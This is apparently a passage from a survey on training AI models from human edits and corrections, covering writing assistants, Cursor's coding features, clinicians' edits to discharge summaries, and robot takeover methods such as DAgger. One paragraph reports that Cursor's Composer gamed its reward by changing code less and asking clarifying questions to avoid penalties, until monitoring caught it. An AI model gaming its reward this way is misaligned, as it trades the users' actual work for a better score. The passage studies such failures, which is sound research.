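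Writers left the AI's text unedited partly because they approved of it. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases. Yet readers who did not know which texts involved AI rated the writers' political opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale in the AI-assisted versions, and most writers said they did not want that. Warning writers about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited. An unedited draft can therefore contain things its user would reject if asked, and outside an experiment the user may not have read it at all.

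The effect of an unedited draft depends on the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the draft becomes a target, so with an edit rate of 23 percent, more than three quarters of the training texts would be the model's own drafts. In DPO, the preferred and rejected texts are identical and cancel out, so the draft has no effect. When edits are treated as a cost, an unedited draft gets a perfect score of zero. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues add that an unedited draft meeting 65 percent of a user's preferences then looks the same as one that meets them all.

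Real users can also keep nearly all of a draft or discard it entirely. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafts reports for analysts in a security operations centre, a team that responds to suspected cyberattacks. The analysts used the draft word for word in 35 of 108 reports and wrote 10 from scratch. Over half of the reports kept at least 95 percent of the draft by the study's measure of reuse, and relatively few fell in the middle. A report written from scratch is effectively an original label, and pairing it with the discarded draft would give DPO two independently written texts.

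Even when people edit at length, they behave more like the weak user. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. By an automatic measure of style, the edited texts moved towards each person's own writing but stayed closer to the AI's. Yet the participants rated the edited texts as no less typical of their style than what they had written alone.

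That result does not fit the theory well. Misra and colleagues' weak user would fix the remaining faults if given enough rounds, because both simulated users have the same ideal, whereas Baumler and colleagues' participants seemed content to stop. Collecting more rounds of edits from such people may produce a model whose drafts they accept, but not one that writes as they would unaided. Whether that is a failure depends on what the model is for. The style measure may pick up features the writers did not care about, and it compared texts from different writing tasks.

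### Edit distance and effort

Companies want edit cost to reflect the work a draft causes, and edit distance is a fair but imperfect measure of that work. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024), Levenshtein distance correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with the time people spent editing. A distance based on data compression reached 0.81 when the calculation also included a text of expert knowledge. The compression-based distance is better suited to block edits, such as moving a paragraph, which Levenshtein distance counts as many separate changes.

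Other researchers weight changes by their type or meaning. *MindCopilot* (2026) proposes such a distance and reports that it tracked editing time more closely than the other measures tested. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied people editing AI-written audio descriptions for blind viewers, and also found that a measure that included meaning and style did better than Levenshtein distance. The paper notes that a small edit can take a lot of judgement while a large one may be mechanical. It suggests using signs of thought before an edit, such as time spent or video replays.

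Editing effort is still not the same as quality. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave AI writing assistants varying portions of a user's true preferences and measured how the accuracy of those portions correlated with edit distance. The correlation was −0.43 on Gao and colleagues' tasks, so better preferences went with fewer edits, but only loosely. It was almost zero (0.01) on a new benchmark they built, in which the simulated user writes each text independently instead of editing the draft. The new benchmark also changed the preferences, but the result makes sense because two people can follow the same preferences and write texts that share few words. The distance between a draft and an original label is therefore a poor substitute for the size of a real edit.

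Editors can also score the drafts directly. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to edit AI-written paragraphs. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), they used 1,000 of these edit pairs to train reward models, some on the pairs as preferences, some on the scores and some on both. The best model picked the better of two texts 74 percent of the time on a benchmark where leading language models of the time did little better than chance. The team then used a reward model to choose among several AI revisions of a text, and experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66 percent of the time. The editors were professionals paid to improve the writing, whereas ordinary users rarely take that much trouble and don't give scores.

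### Coding products that learn from their users

The clearest public figures from a commercial product come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept with a single key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the feature on those decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

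$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model gains by speaking up only when $p$ is above 25 percent.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions for the same amount of coding hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The model mainly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected, which distracts programmers less but is not the same as writing better code.

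This kind of training needs reactions to the current model, for much the same reason that old post-edits lose their value. Cursor therefore released new versions of Tab throughout the day. Deploying each version and collecting the next batch of data took one and a half to two hours.

The company later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a test that gave some users the newly trained model. Its changes to the code were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in place, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Checking whether code remains in place is a stronger test than checking whether the user accepted it, although users may also keep code they haven't read.

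Both reports describe rewards based on how users react, and neither mentions using the users' rewritten code as a target or as half of a preference pair. GitHub says it went beyond targets in its own suggestion feature because supervised fine-tuning shows a model what a good edit is but not what makes an edit bad. It used reinforcement learning with an automatic grader instead of its users' corrections.

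Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Part of the reward depended on the code it changed, so it could avoid a penalty by not changing any. It began to answer risky requests with clarifying questions and edited code less often. Monitoring revealed the problem, and Jackson and colleagues changed the reward. A model trained to minimise an edit cost could exploit the same loophole by not writing a draft, because the user would have nothing to correct.

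## Edits to hospital discharge summaries that add unseen information

Doctors who edit a discharge summary often know things the model was never told, and may add a new test result or something the patient's daughter mentioned. Such an edit improves the summary but makes it a poor training target, because the model could not have inferred the added fact from its input. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues test what happens when a model trains on these edits, and whether undoing them first prevents the harm. They also train models on clinicians' original notes, a comparison that most studies of edits lack.

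### How a true statement becomes a bad target

Let $x$ be the records the model receives and $z$ the information that only the clinician has. With unlimited data, supervised fine-tuning on edited versions leads the model to write each text with probability

$$P(y_{\text{new}} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y_{\text{new}} \mid x, z).$$

A model trained on the edited summaries learns to guess the missing information and write what a clinician would write if the guess were true. Suppose doctors add a potassium level to 40 percent of one kind of summary, always from laboratory results the model can't see. The model learns to report a potassium level in about 40 percent of such summaries, with values that are common in similar patients. Many of those values will be wrong. DPO has the same weakness, because the added fact appears only in the preferred text. Yao and colleagues' alignment-based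 loss has it too.

Jeong and colleagues measured how common such edits are in 30,000 encounters between 2023 and 2026 in which a commercial product had drafted the note and a clinician had edited it. They looked at the assessment and plan, which gives the diagnosis and next steps. A language model flagged 57 percent of the notes as containing at least one edit that the product's input did not support. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 20 and confirmed 80 percent of the flags. The paper multiplies the two figures to get 45.6 percent, and so claims that more than 45 percent of edited notes contain such an edit.

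With only 20 notes checked, the 95 percent confidence interval for the confirmed share is about 58 to 92 percent, which gives an estimate between 33 and 52 percent. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out unsupported edits in notes that the language model did not flag.

### Three distinctions between edits

Jeong and colleagues first divide the changes between a draft and its edited version into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change that a single intention explains. If a clinician shortens "fever and cough" to "fever" because the patient had no cough, that is one atomic edit. Correcting a drug dose in the same sentence would be another.

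They then classify each edit in three ways. An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content, such as replacing the cardiac intensive care unit with the surgical one, and non-clinical if it changes only the form, such as "year old" to "y.o." A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it, as when a clinician adds a drug that the nursing notes mention. Adding a laboratory result that is missing from the input is ungrounded, even if the result is correct. An edit is general (the paper calls it global) if most clinicians would make it, such as correcting a wrong diagnosis, and personal if it reflects one clinician's habits, such as a preference for bullet points.

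Clinical edits can be personal too, because clinicians differ in how much background they include and how cautiously they phrase a diagnosis.

Suppose a model drafts, "The patient received antibiotics for pneumonia and improved." The doctor changes this to "Pt received vancomycin for pneumonia and improved. Her daughter will manage her medicines at home." The hospital's notes mention vancomycin but not a daughter.

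| Change | Clinical? | Grounded? | General or personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient" becomes "Pt" | no | – | personal |
| "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | yes | yes | general |
| New sentence about the daughter | yes | no | general |

The first of two filters undoes ungrounded edits, which leaves "Pt received vancomycin for pneumonia and improved." The second, stricter filter also undoes personal edits, so "Pt" becomes "The patient" again. To undo an edit, software deletes text the clinician added, restores text the clinician deleted, or changes replaced wording back to the draft's. A language model then repairs any broken sentences, although skipping this step made little difference in a test with one of the models.

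Restoring deleted text can make the target false even though it agrees with the model's input. For example, when a doctor removes a diagnosis because a colleague ruled it out by phone, the filter may restore it if the notes still support it. The filter also leaves in any errors in the draft that the clinician overlooked.

### How reliably a model can sort the edits

GPT-5.5 receives the draft, the edited version and all the patient's earlier notes, then lists the atomic edits and tags each one. Jeong and colleagues compared its tags with nurse practitioners' judgements and, for grounding, with an existing set of clinicians' judgements.

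| Distinction | Tagger agrees with experts | Experts agree unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150) | 63% |
| General or personal | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

The 78 percent is for edits to one model's drafts, and the figures for two other models were 80 and 75 percent. The tagger did no better than chance at telling general edits from personal ones. It had labelled 13 of the 25 edits general and 12 personal, so random labels would have agreed with the experts about half the time. The experts did see a real difference, since all three agreed more often than the quarter of the time expected from guessing. The sample deliberately included many unusual edits, such as general changes of form, so the tagger may do better on typical ones.

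The judgements on grounding come from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which split hospital summaries for 100 patients into 13,290 statements and had three clinicians check each one against the patient's notes. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. A typical clinician-written summary contained 49 single claims, so one person would need about two hours to check it. Few hospitals have enough clinician time to check thousands of training examples this way.

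Chung and colleagues also built an automatic checker, which agreed with the clinicians on 89 percent of claims from model-written summaries. On claims from clinician-written summaries, it agreed 79 percent of the time, even when it only had to decide whether the notes supported a claim. The team predicted that editing a model's draft would lower agreement towards 79 percent, and the tagger's 75 to 80 percent is close to that.

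### Training on raw and filtered edits

No public dataset contains real drafts and clinicians' edits to them, so Jeong and colleagues simulated the edits. They used 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) used each patient's earlier notes to draft the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the main events, diagnoses and treatments of a stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary a clinician had written for that patient. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged all of them reasonable.

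Each model was fine-tuned on between 3,302 and 4,775 edited versions of its own drafts. The differences between the drafts and the edited versions were used only to decide which changes to undo in the target.

The table shows results for two of the models. MEDCON measures how well the medical concepts in a summary match those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is a rating from 1 to 5, and the last column is the share of claims that the earlier notes support.

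| Model | Training | MEDCON | Accuracy | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 0.229 | 2.32 | 86.4% |
| Gemma | Raw edits | 0.359 | 2.14 | 79.9% |
| Gemma | Ungrounded edits undone | 0.355 | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| Qwen | None | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90.0% |
| Qwen | Raw edits | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75.3% |
| Qwen | Ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88.0% |

Training on the raw edits brought the models' summaries closer to what clinicians write but made them less accurate. For example, Llama's MEDCON score, which measures overlap in medical concepts, rose from 0.290 to 0.363, while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. Training on the edits with the ungrounded ones undone kept nearly all of the gain in overlap. It also restored most of Qwen's lost accuracy and made Gemma more accurate than before training.

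To find the cause, Jeong and colleagues undid different shares of Qwen's ungrounded edits, chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 1.94 with none undone to 2.21, 2.40, 2.72 and 3.32 with 30, 50, 75 and 100 percent undone. Overlap, measured by MEDCON, stayed between 0.371 and 0.382 throughout. The ungrounded edits therefore caused most of the loss in accuracy. They added so little overlap partly because the team had removed unsupported claims from the reference summaries, so a model could earn no credit for reproducing them.

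The supported share also doesn't account for length. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training and 220 after training on the filtered edits. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the number of unsupported claims per summary more than doubled, although their share rose only from 10 to 12 percent. Under the same assumption, training on the raw edits increased the number of unsupported claims about sixfold.

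Undoing personal edits as well gave Qwen and Llama their best grounding scores but less overlap with clinicians' summaries. Some of the edits tagged as personal must have carried useful content, which is unsurprising because the tagger chose almost at random. Imitating the clinician's style also raises overlap scores. Models trained on drafts after the content step alone scored lower than models trained on drafts that GPT-5.5 had also matched to the clinician's style.

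For 10 admissions, nurse practitioners then compared the summaries each model wrote before and after training. They judged only which summary the patient's notes supported better.

| Training | Better than before | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits undone | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits undone | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The drop from eight worse summaries to one is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 10 admissions, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two filters.

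### Edited drafts against the notes clinicians wrote

MIMIC-III contains the clinicians' own summaries, so the team also fine-tuned the same models on those original labels. The table compares the results on ROUGE-L and BLEU-2, two measures of shared wording that range from 0 to 1. The references are again clinicians' summaries with unsupported claims removed.

| Training | Gemma ROUGE-L | Gemma BLEU-2 | Qwen ROUGE-L | Qwen BLEU-2 | Llama ROUGE-L | Llama BLEU-2 |
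|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.138 | 0.173 | 0.094 | 0.191 | 0.186 |
| Clinicians' own summaries | 0.279 | 0.257 | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Edited drafts | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.274 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| Edited drafts, ungrounded edits undone | 0.257 | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.270 | 0.248 |

Models trained on the original labels beat those trained on the raw edited drafts in five of six columns, and those trained on the filtered drafts also in five of six, though sometimes very narrowly. The original labels had an advantage because the references used for scoring are the same kind of text. In translation, training on edits had the advantage when researchers scored models against post-edits.

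Original labels have the same problem as raw edits. Training on them lowered all three measures of grounding for all three models, because the clinicians who wrote these summaries also knew things that the available notes do not contain. A hospital that paid for new summaries instead of using edited drafts would therefore still train its model to invent facts.

The edited drafts and the original labels are less independent here than they would be in a hospital, because GPT-5.5 took every fact it added from the clinician's summary. Each edited draft therefore mixes the initial draft with the original label. The experiment cannot show how edits by a busy clinician who has not written a summary would compare with original labels.

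The study also lacks a model trained on clinicians' summaries that were filtered in the same way. The team could have trained one, since it had already removed unsupported claims from the test set summaries. If that model had performed as well as the one trained on filtered edits, the benefit would have come from the filtering, and starting from a draft would hardly have mattered.

Edits make filtering easier because only the changed passages need checking, and an edit that fails can be replaced with the draft's original wording. That wording is not fully reliable, though, because the notes did not support 10 to 14 percent of the claims that Qwen and Gemma made before training.

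### Simulated edits and the edits clinicians make

The simulated edits were much heavier than real ones seem to be. They made Llama's drafts 1.5 times as long on average, Gemma's 1.9 times and Qwen's 2.9 times, with 23 to 25 atomic edits per summary. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of nine insertions, deletions and replacements per note in 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, where software drafts notes from recorded visits. An earlier analysis by the same team found that the final notes were slightly shorter than the drafts. Visit notes differ from discharge summaries, but clinicians who mostly trim and adjust would give a model fewer new facts to learn, whether true or invented.

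Most real edits change clinical content. Of the 713 edited passages, 40 percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medication and 26 percent diagnoses, with some passages in more than one category. Only 12 percent involved terminology and 7 percent style. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", correcting the dose of an epilepsy drug. The researchers did not have the recordings, so they could not tell whether an added fact had come up during the visit.

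For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the Irvine team interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's software about why they edit its drafts. Several said they add that the patient denied certain symptoms, because the draft left this out. These additions are grounded in the conversation, since the patient answered the question aloud. Others go beyond it. An oncologist described listing far more detail about consent than doctors naturally say to patients, because billing rules require it. A model that learned to do this from the edits would record discussions that may never have taken place.

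Clinicians also edit how certain a statement sounds. One interviewee writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, for legal protection. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a larger comparison of drafts and final notes, found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it. The size of the change depended on which company's software wrote the draft, so training one product on edits to another's drafts may make it too cautious or not cautious enough. Changes in certainty made up 4 percent of the edited passages at Irvine but 1 to 2 percent of the simulated changes.

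Individual editing habits can strongly affect real data. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that a cluster of 28 heavy editors, 13.5 percent of the clinicians, cut an average of 133 everyday terms. The median clinician cut 8 in the history section, where editing varied most. The heavy editors were probably restructuring whole drafts. Undoing personal edits would limit the heavy editors' influence on a shared model only if the tagger could identify those edits.

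### Missing records and a single model

The simulation probably overstates how often clinicians add unseen facts. The tagger labeled about 28 percent of the edits to Llama's drafts as ungrounded. But MIMIC-III consists mainly of intensive-care notes and reports on scans and heart tests, and lacks notes from other wards and outpatient clinics, so some of the "unseen" facts were in records that a model installed in the hospital could have read.

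GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated edits and also did the tagging and undoing, so it may find its own additions unusually easy to recognise. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and undoing instead, the two models agreed on whether to keep or undo an edit in 82 to 83 percent of matched cases. Filtering still helped, but Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85, compared with 3.32 when GPT-5.5 did the filtering. Undoing three quarters of the ungrounded edits gave a similar score of 2.72. GPT-5.5 still wrote the edits in this test, so nobody has yet shown how well the method works on human edits.

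Another remedy is to give the model the missing information. The clinicians at Irvine asked for software that reads the patient's record as well as listens to the visit. Some already describe aloud what a recording would miss, such as which arm has the rash when a patient only points to it. The new input may then support an edit that the old input didn't, so the model can learn from it without guessing.

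## Human takeovers of robots

A person must correct a robot while it is moving, whereas clinicians edit a draft after the software has finished it. Each action the robot takes changes the situation it faces next. In robot learning, the original labels are demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while the system records the camera images and the person's actions. A policy, the model that controls the robot, learns to copy those actions. The corrections are interventions, or takeovers, in which a person takes control from a running policy.

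### Why copying demonstrations can fail

Skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observed this in two video games. They trained a controller to steer a kart by copying a human player, but more laps of human driving did not improve it because the laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The controller trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, where the expert had never had to jump.

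The damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can spoil. This quadratic growth does occur in some tasks.

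### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record expert demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy, so that it reaches the states its own mistakes lead to. The expert may control a random share of the steps, which shrinks from round to round.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each state visited.
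4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

When the expert's action differs from the policy's, the expert's label is a correction, but DAgger trains only on the expert's action and ignores the one it replaced. DAgger's advantage over demonstrations therefore comes from collecting labels in the states the policy itself reaches.

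With enough rounds and unlimited data in each, some policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy can achieve on the states visited during training, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The bound is useful only if the expert can recover quickly. For a car drifting towards the verge, $u$ may be a few steps. But if a robot drops a glass, no later action helps, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

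If a task has 100 steps, the error rate is 0.1 percent and an expert loses at most three steps to any mistake, then plain imitation loses at most 10 extra steps and DAgger at most 0.3, leaving the constant aside. For a task twice as long, the limits are 40 and 0.6. This comparison makes DAgger look better than it is, because it assumes the same error rate for both methods. DAgger's error rate covers a wider and more awkward range of states, so it is harder to keep at 0.1 percent.

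With limited data, the guarantee also needs a number of rounds that grows with $u^2T^2$, which is 90,000 in the example before constant factors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that the bounds rest on assumptions and do not guarantee performance with finite data. In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds, and the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

### Letting a person decide when to take over

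DAgger's third step is awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (*HG-DAgger*, 2018) point out that drivers steer by watching how the car responds, so they give poor labels when the car doesn't respond to their steering. If control switches at random between person and policy, the car seems to respond late, and drivers may overcorrect.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives a car until a person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the person's actions during the takeover to the training data.

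Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a simulated car that had to weave between parked cars. Every method started from a policy trained on 10,000 human actions and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Collisions and departures from the road fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger or plain imitation. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect this was because the human labels got worse. If so, the labels from takeovers were more accurate than DAgger's, in addition to coming from useful situations.

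Unlike DAgger, HG-DAgger collects no labels for the moments before a takeover, when the policy was going wrong, so DAgger's bound does not directly cover it. It also needs a person who can spot danger and react quickly. If that person acts on something the policy's sensors do not register, the action is as hard to learn from as a clinician's ungrounded edit.

Sirius, a later system from Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, also uses the timing of takeovers to judge the robot's own actions. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes Sirius as treating a takeover both as a corrective label and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. Sirius gives takeover data more weight in training, much as dense DPO does with corrected words in image descriptions. It treats the robot's actions just before a takeover as suspect, since the robot was probably already making the mistake.

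An experiment by Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, supports that suspicion. They made some moments four times as likely to appear in training. The robot succeeded most often when these were only the moments just after a correction began, and less often when they also included the moments just before.

### Takeovers compared with more demonstrations

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, compared takeovers with additional original labels on a real two-armed robot. For each of seven tasks, they trained a first policy on 30 demonstrations and then tried three ways of adding data. They recorded ten more complete demonstrations from ordinary starting positions, collected takeovers in which the operator decided when to take and return control, and collected takeovers in which their AutoIntervene software made both decisions.

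Tang and Zhi collected takeovers in two rounds and trained a new policy after each. For each task, they kept the takeover segments from five successful runs per round. This made ten runs in total, the same number that supplied the extra demonstrations.

AutoIntervene compares the current camera images and the policy's planned movements with the training data. If it fails twice in a row to find a good match for both, it hands control to the operator. The policy keeps planning in the background and regains control once its plans match recorded behaviour again. Its thresholds come from six demonstrations left out of training.

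The table gives success rates in percent over 25 unassisted runs per task, with takeover results after the second round.

| Task | First policy | Ten more demonstrations | Manual takeovers | AutoIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pegged object apart and box the parts | 16 | 60 | 56 | 72 |
| Pass a wooden potato between hands and box it | 44 | 64 | 80 | 76 |
| Fold a towel | 56 | 68 | 100 | 96 |
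| Fold a towel and bag it with some pegs | 24 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Open a box, fill it and close the lid | 8 | 60 | 92 | 100 |
| Sort wooden plants into matching slots | 24 | 32 | 56 | 72 |
| Fold a towel and pack it in a box | 44 | 68 | 60 | 84 |
| Average | 30.9 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| Extra recording time per task | – | 466 s | 180 s | 123 s |

AutoIntervene required 74 percent less extra recording time than the additional demonstrations, and manual takeovers required 61 percent less. Recording time includes only the seconds when a person controlled the robot. With manual takeovers, somebody also has to watch every run, and failed runs contributed no training data. The saving in working hours is therefore probably smaller.

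AutoIntervene scored 24.0 points higher than training on the extra demonstrations. Manual takeovers, which collect data on the policy's own failures, account for 12.6 of those points, and automatic switching accounts for the other 11.4. Each average comes from 175 test runs, so each of these two differences has a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to show which contributed more.

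The benefit of targeting also varied by task. Manual takeovers beat the extra demonstrations by 16 to 32 points on four tasks but trailed them by 4 to 8 points on the other three. AutoIntervene beat the extra demonstrations on all seven.

Weighting may explain part of the 12.6 points. In each round, Tang and Zhi drew a third of the training samples from the new takeovers, which made up less than a tenth of the recorded time. A second of new takeover data therefore counted roughly five to nine times as much as a second of older data. They mention no special weighting for the extra demonstrations, which already made up about a third of their dataset.

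The number of rounds may also matter. After one round, manual takeovers reached 45.7 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for the extra demonstrations, though with half as many runs. AutoIntervene had already reached 59.4 percent.

Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage of automatic switching to people returning control too late. The recording then includes movements the policy already performs well, which dilute the correction. The shorter recordings fit this explanation, but trimming the ends of the manual recordings would have tested it directly.

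Further rounds helped on two longer tasks. After three rounds with AutoIntervene, success rose from 28 to 88 percent on one task and from 8 to 48 percent on the other. With extra demonstrations instead, success was 52 and 28 percent.

### Weighting compared with plain aggregation

AutoIntervene gives all new takeover data the same extra weight. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead weight each second of movement by how far it advanced the task (*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*). They build a graph of recorded states, connecting two states if one followed the other in a recording, or if they look alike in all three camera views and the gripper is equally open. The shortest path from a state to a successful ending gives the number of steps remaining, which they convert into a progress score between 0 and 1.

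If a second of movement raises this score by $\Delta$, its weight in training is

$$w = 1 + 0.5\tanh(20\Delta).$$

A gain of 0.05 gives a weight of 1.38. The weight is 0 if the movement gains almost nothing or falls back too far along the way. Training can therefore use the good seconds of a failed run and leave out the bad seconds of a successful one.

The formula does not use the times of takeovers. Even so, on one assembly task, it gave the robot's actions just before a takeover only 0.42 times the normal weight, which further supports Sirius's approach.

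Li and colleagues tested the method on vision-language-action models, large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives success rates in percent for inserting a graphics card into a motherboard.

| Model | Before | Plain, round 2 | Weighted, round 2 | Plain, round 3 | Weighted, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0 | 17 | 67 | 63 | 92 |
| π0.5 | 3 | 18 | 69 | 55 | 93 |
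| SmolVLA | 0 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 35 |

After the first round, the two methods were within 6 points of each other for every model. By the third, weighting was 21 to 38 points ahead. The data for this task consisted of 125 demonstrations and 390 later runs by the robot, so it took much more effort than Tang and Zhi's experiment.

Plain aggregation here means copying everything in the recordings with equal weight, including the robot's own mistakes. HG-DAgger would have kept only the person's actions from those runs. Without a comparison to that simpler method, it is unclear how much of the gain requires the graph and how much would come from leaving out the robot's errors.

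### Small pushes in place of full takeovers

During a full takeover, the person cannot tell what the policy was about to do, and the sudden change of control can jolt a robot that is pressing against something. Xu and colleagues avoid both problems by letting the policy keep running while a person pushes on a handle attached to the arm. The arm yields like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it one centimetre.

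The system records the contact forces and how far the push moved the arm from its planned path. A small second policy learns to predict that change, and the robot adds the prediction to the original policy's output. DAgger and HG-DAgger, by contrast, learn only from the corrected action. The data also include moments without a correction, labelled as zero change, so that the second policy learns when to leave the original policy's output unchanged.

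Xu and colleagues tested this on two tasks, standing books up on a shelf and fitting a belt over two pulleys. They trained the original policy on 150 demonstrations and collected 50 runs with corrections. Success rose from 40 to 100 percent on the books and from 20 to 70 percent on the belt. When they trained the same kind of second policy on full takeovers, it succeeded 55 percent of the time on the books and 40 percent on the belt. With 20 test runs each, the advantage of corrections over takeovers is convincing on the books, but on the belt (14 successes against 8) it could be chance.

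Much of the improvement depended on measuring force. The best version without force data scored 45 points lower on the book task and 20 points lower on the belt task. New demonstrations recorded with the same sensor could also have supplied this data, without corrections.

The training method also mattered. Retraining the original policy on the old and new data together lowered success by 1.7 points on the book task and raised it by 5 points on the belt task, averaged across data collection methods. Xu and colleagues think the 150 original demonstrations outweighed the corrections, which is a reason to give corrections extra weight, as Tang and Zhi did. Fine-tuning on the new data alone lowered success by 30 points on the book task and 15 on the belt task.

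More frequent updates did not help either. On the book task, a second policy updated after every ten new runs ended up failing every time, while one trained once on all 50 runs always succeeded. DAgger's repeated rounds therefore do not guarantee improvement when each update is small.

### Late, early and imperfect takeovers

Imitating a takeover works best if the person acted well and at the right moment. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked this with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. To judge each action, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and a function that estimates how promising a situation is.

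People generally took over after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to a single bad action. Their corrections scored worse than both the reference policy's actions and human demonstrations. The corrections also sometimes followed a different plan from the one the policy eventually adopted, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A policy trained to copy such corrections can end up mixing two plans that would each have worked alone.

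People also step in early because they expect a failure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *TimelyDAgger* that an early takeover can record a long stretch that the policy already handles well, while a late one may miss part of what the policy needs to learn.

In one method, the robot asks for help when the policy's internal features look unusual, and a human expert then finishes the task. The system uses the expert's first movements to adjust when the robot asks for help in the future. The robot will ask sooner if the expert began by undoing its last movement, and later if the policy would have made the same movements as the expert. With the same number of expert actions, policies trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with the alternatives in most of the settings tested.

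Imperfect takeovers can still be valuable. In Tang and Zhi's experiment, manual takeovers more than doubled the average success rate. Imperfections are a problem mainly when training treats each human action as the best one available, which reinforcement learning does not require.

### Takeovers as rewards and preferences

In reinforcement learning, a policy can surpass its human teacher by trial and error if something signals success. Takeovers can guide this search. HIL-SERL, a widely used method, adds them to the experience the policy learns from. RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins, much as an edit cost penalises a draft that needs changes.

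Teegavarapu and colleagues do the reverse and reward the human's actions with a bonus $b$. Their method estimates the value of an action as

$$r + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a'),$$

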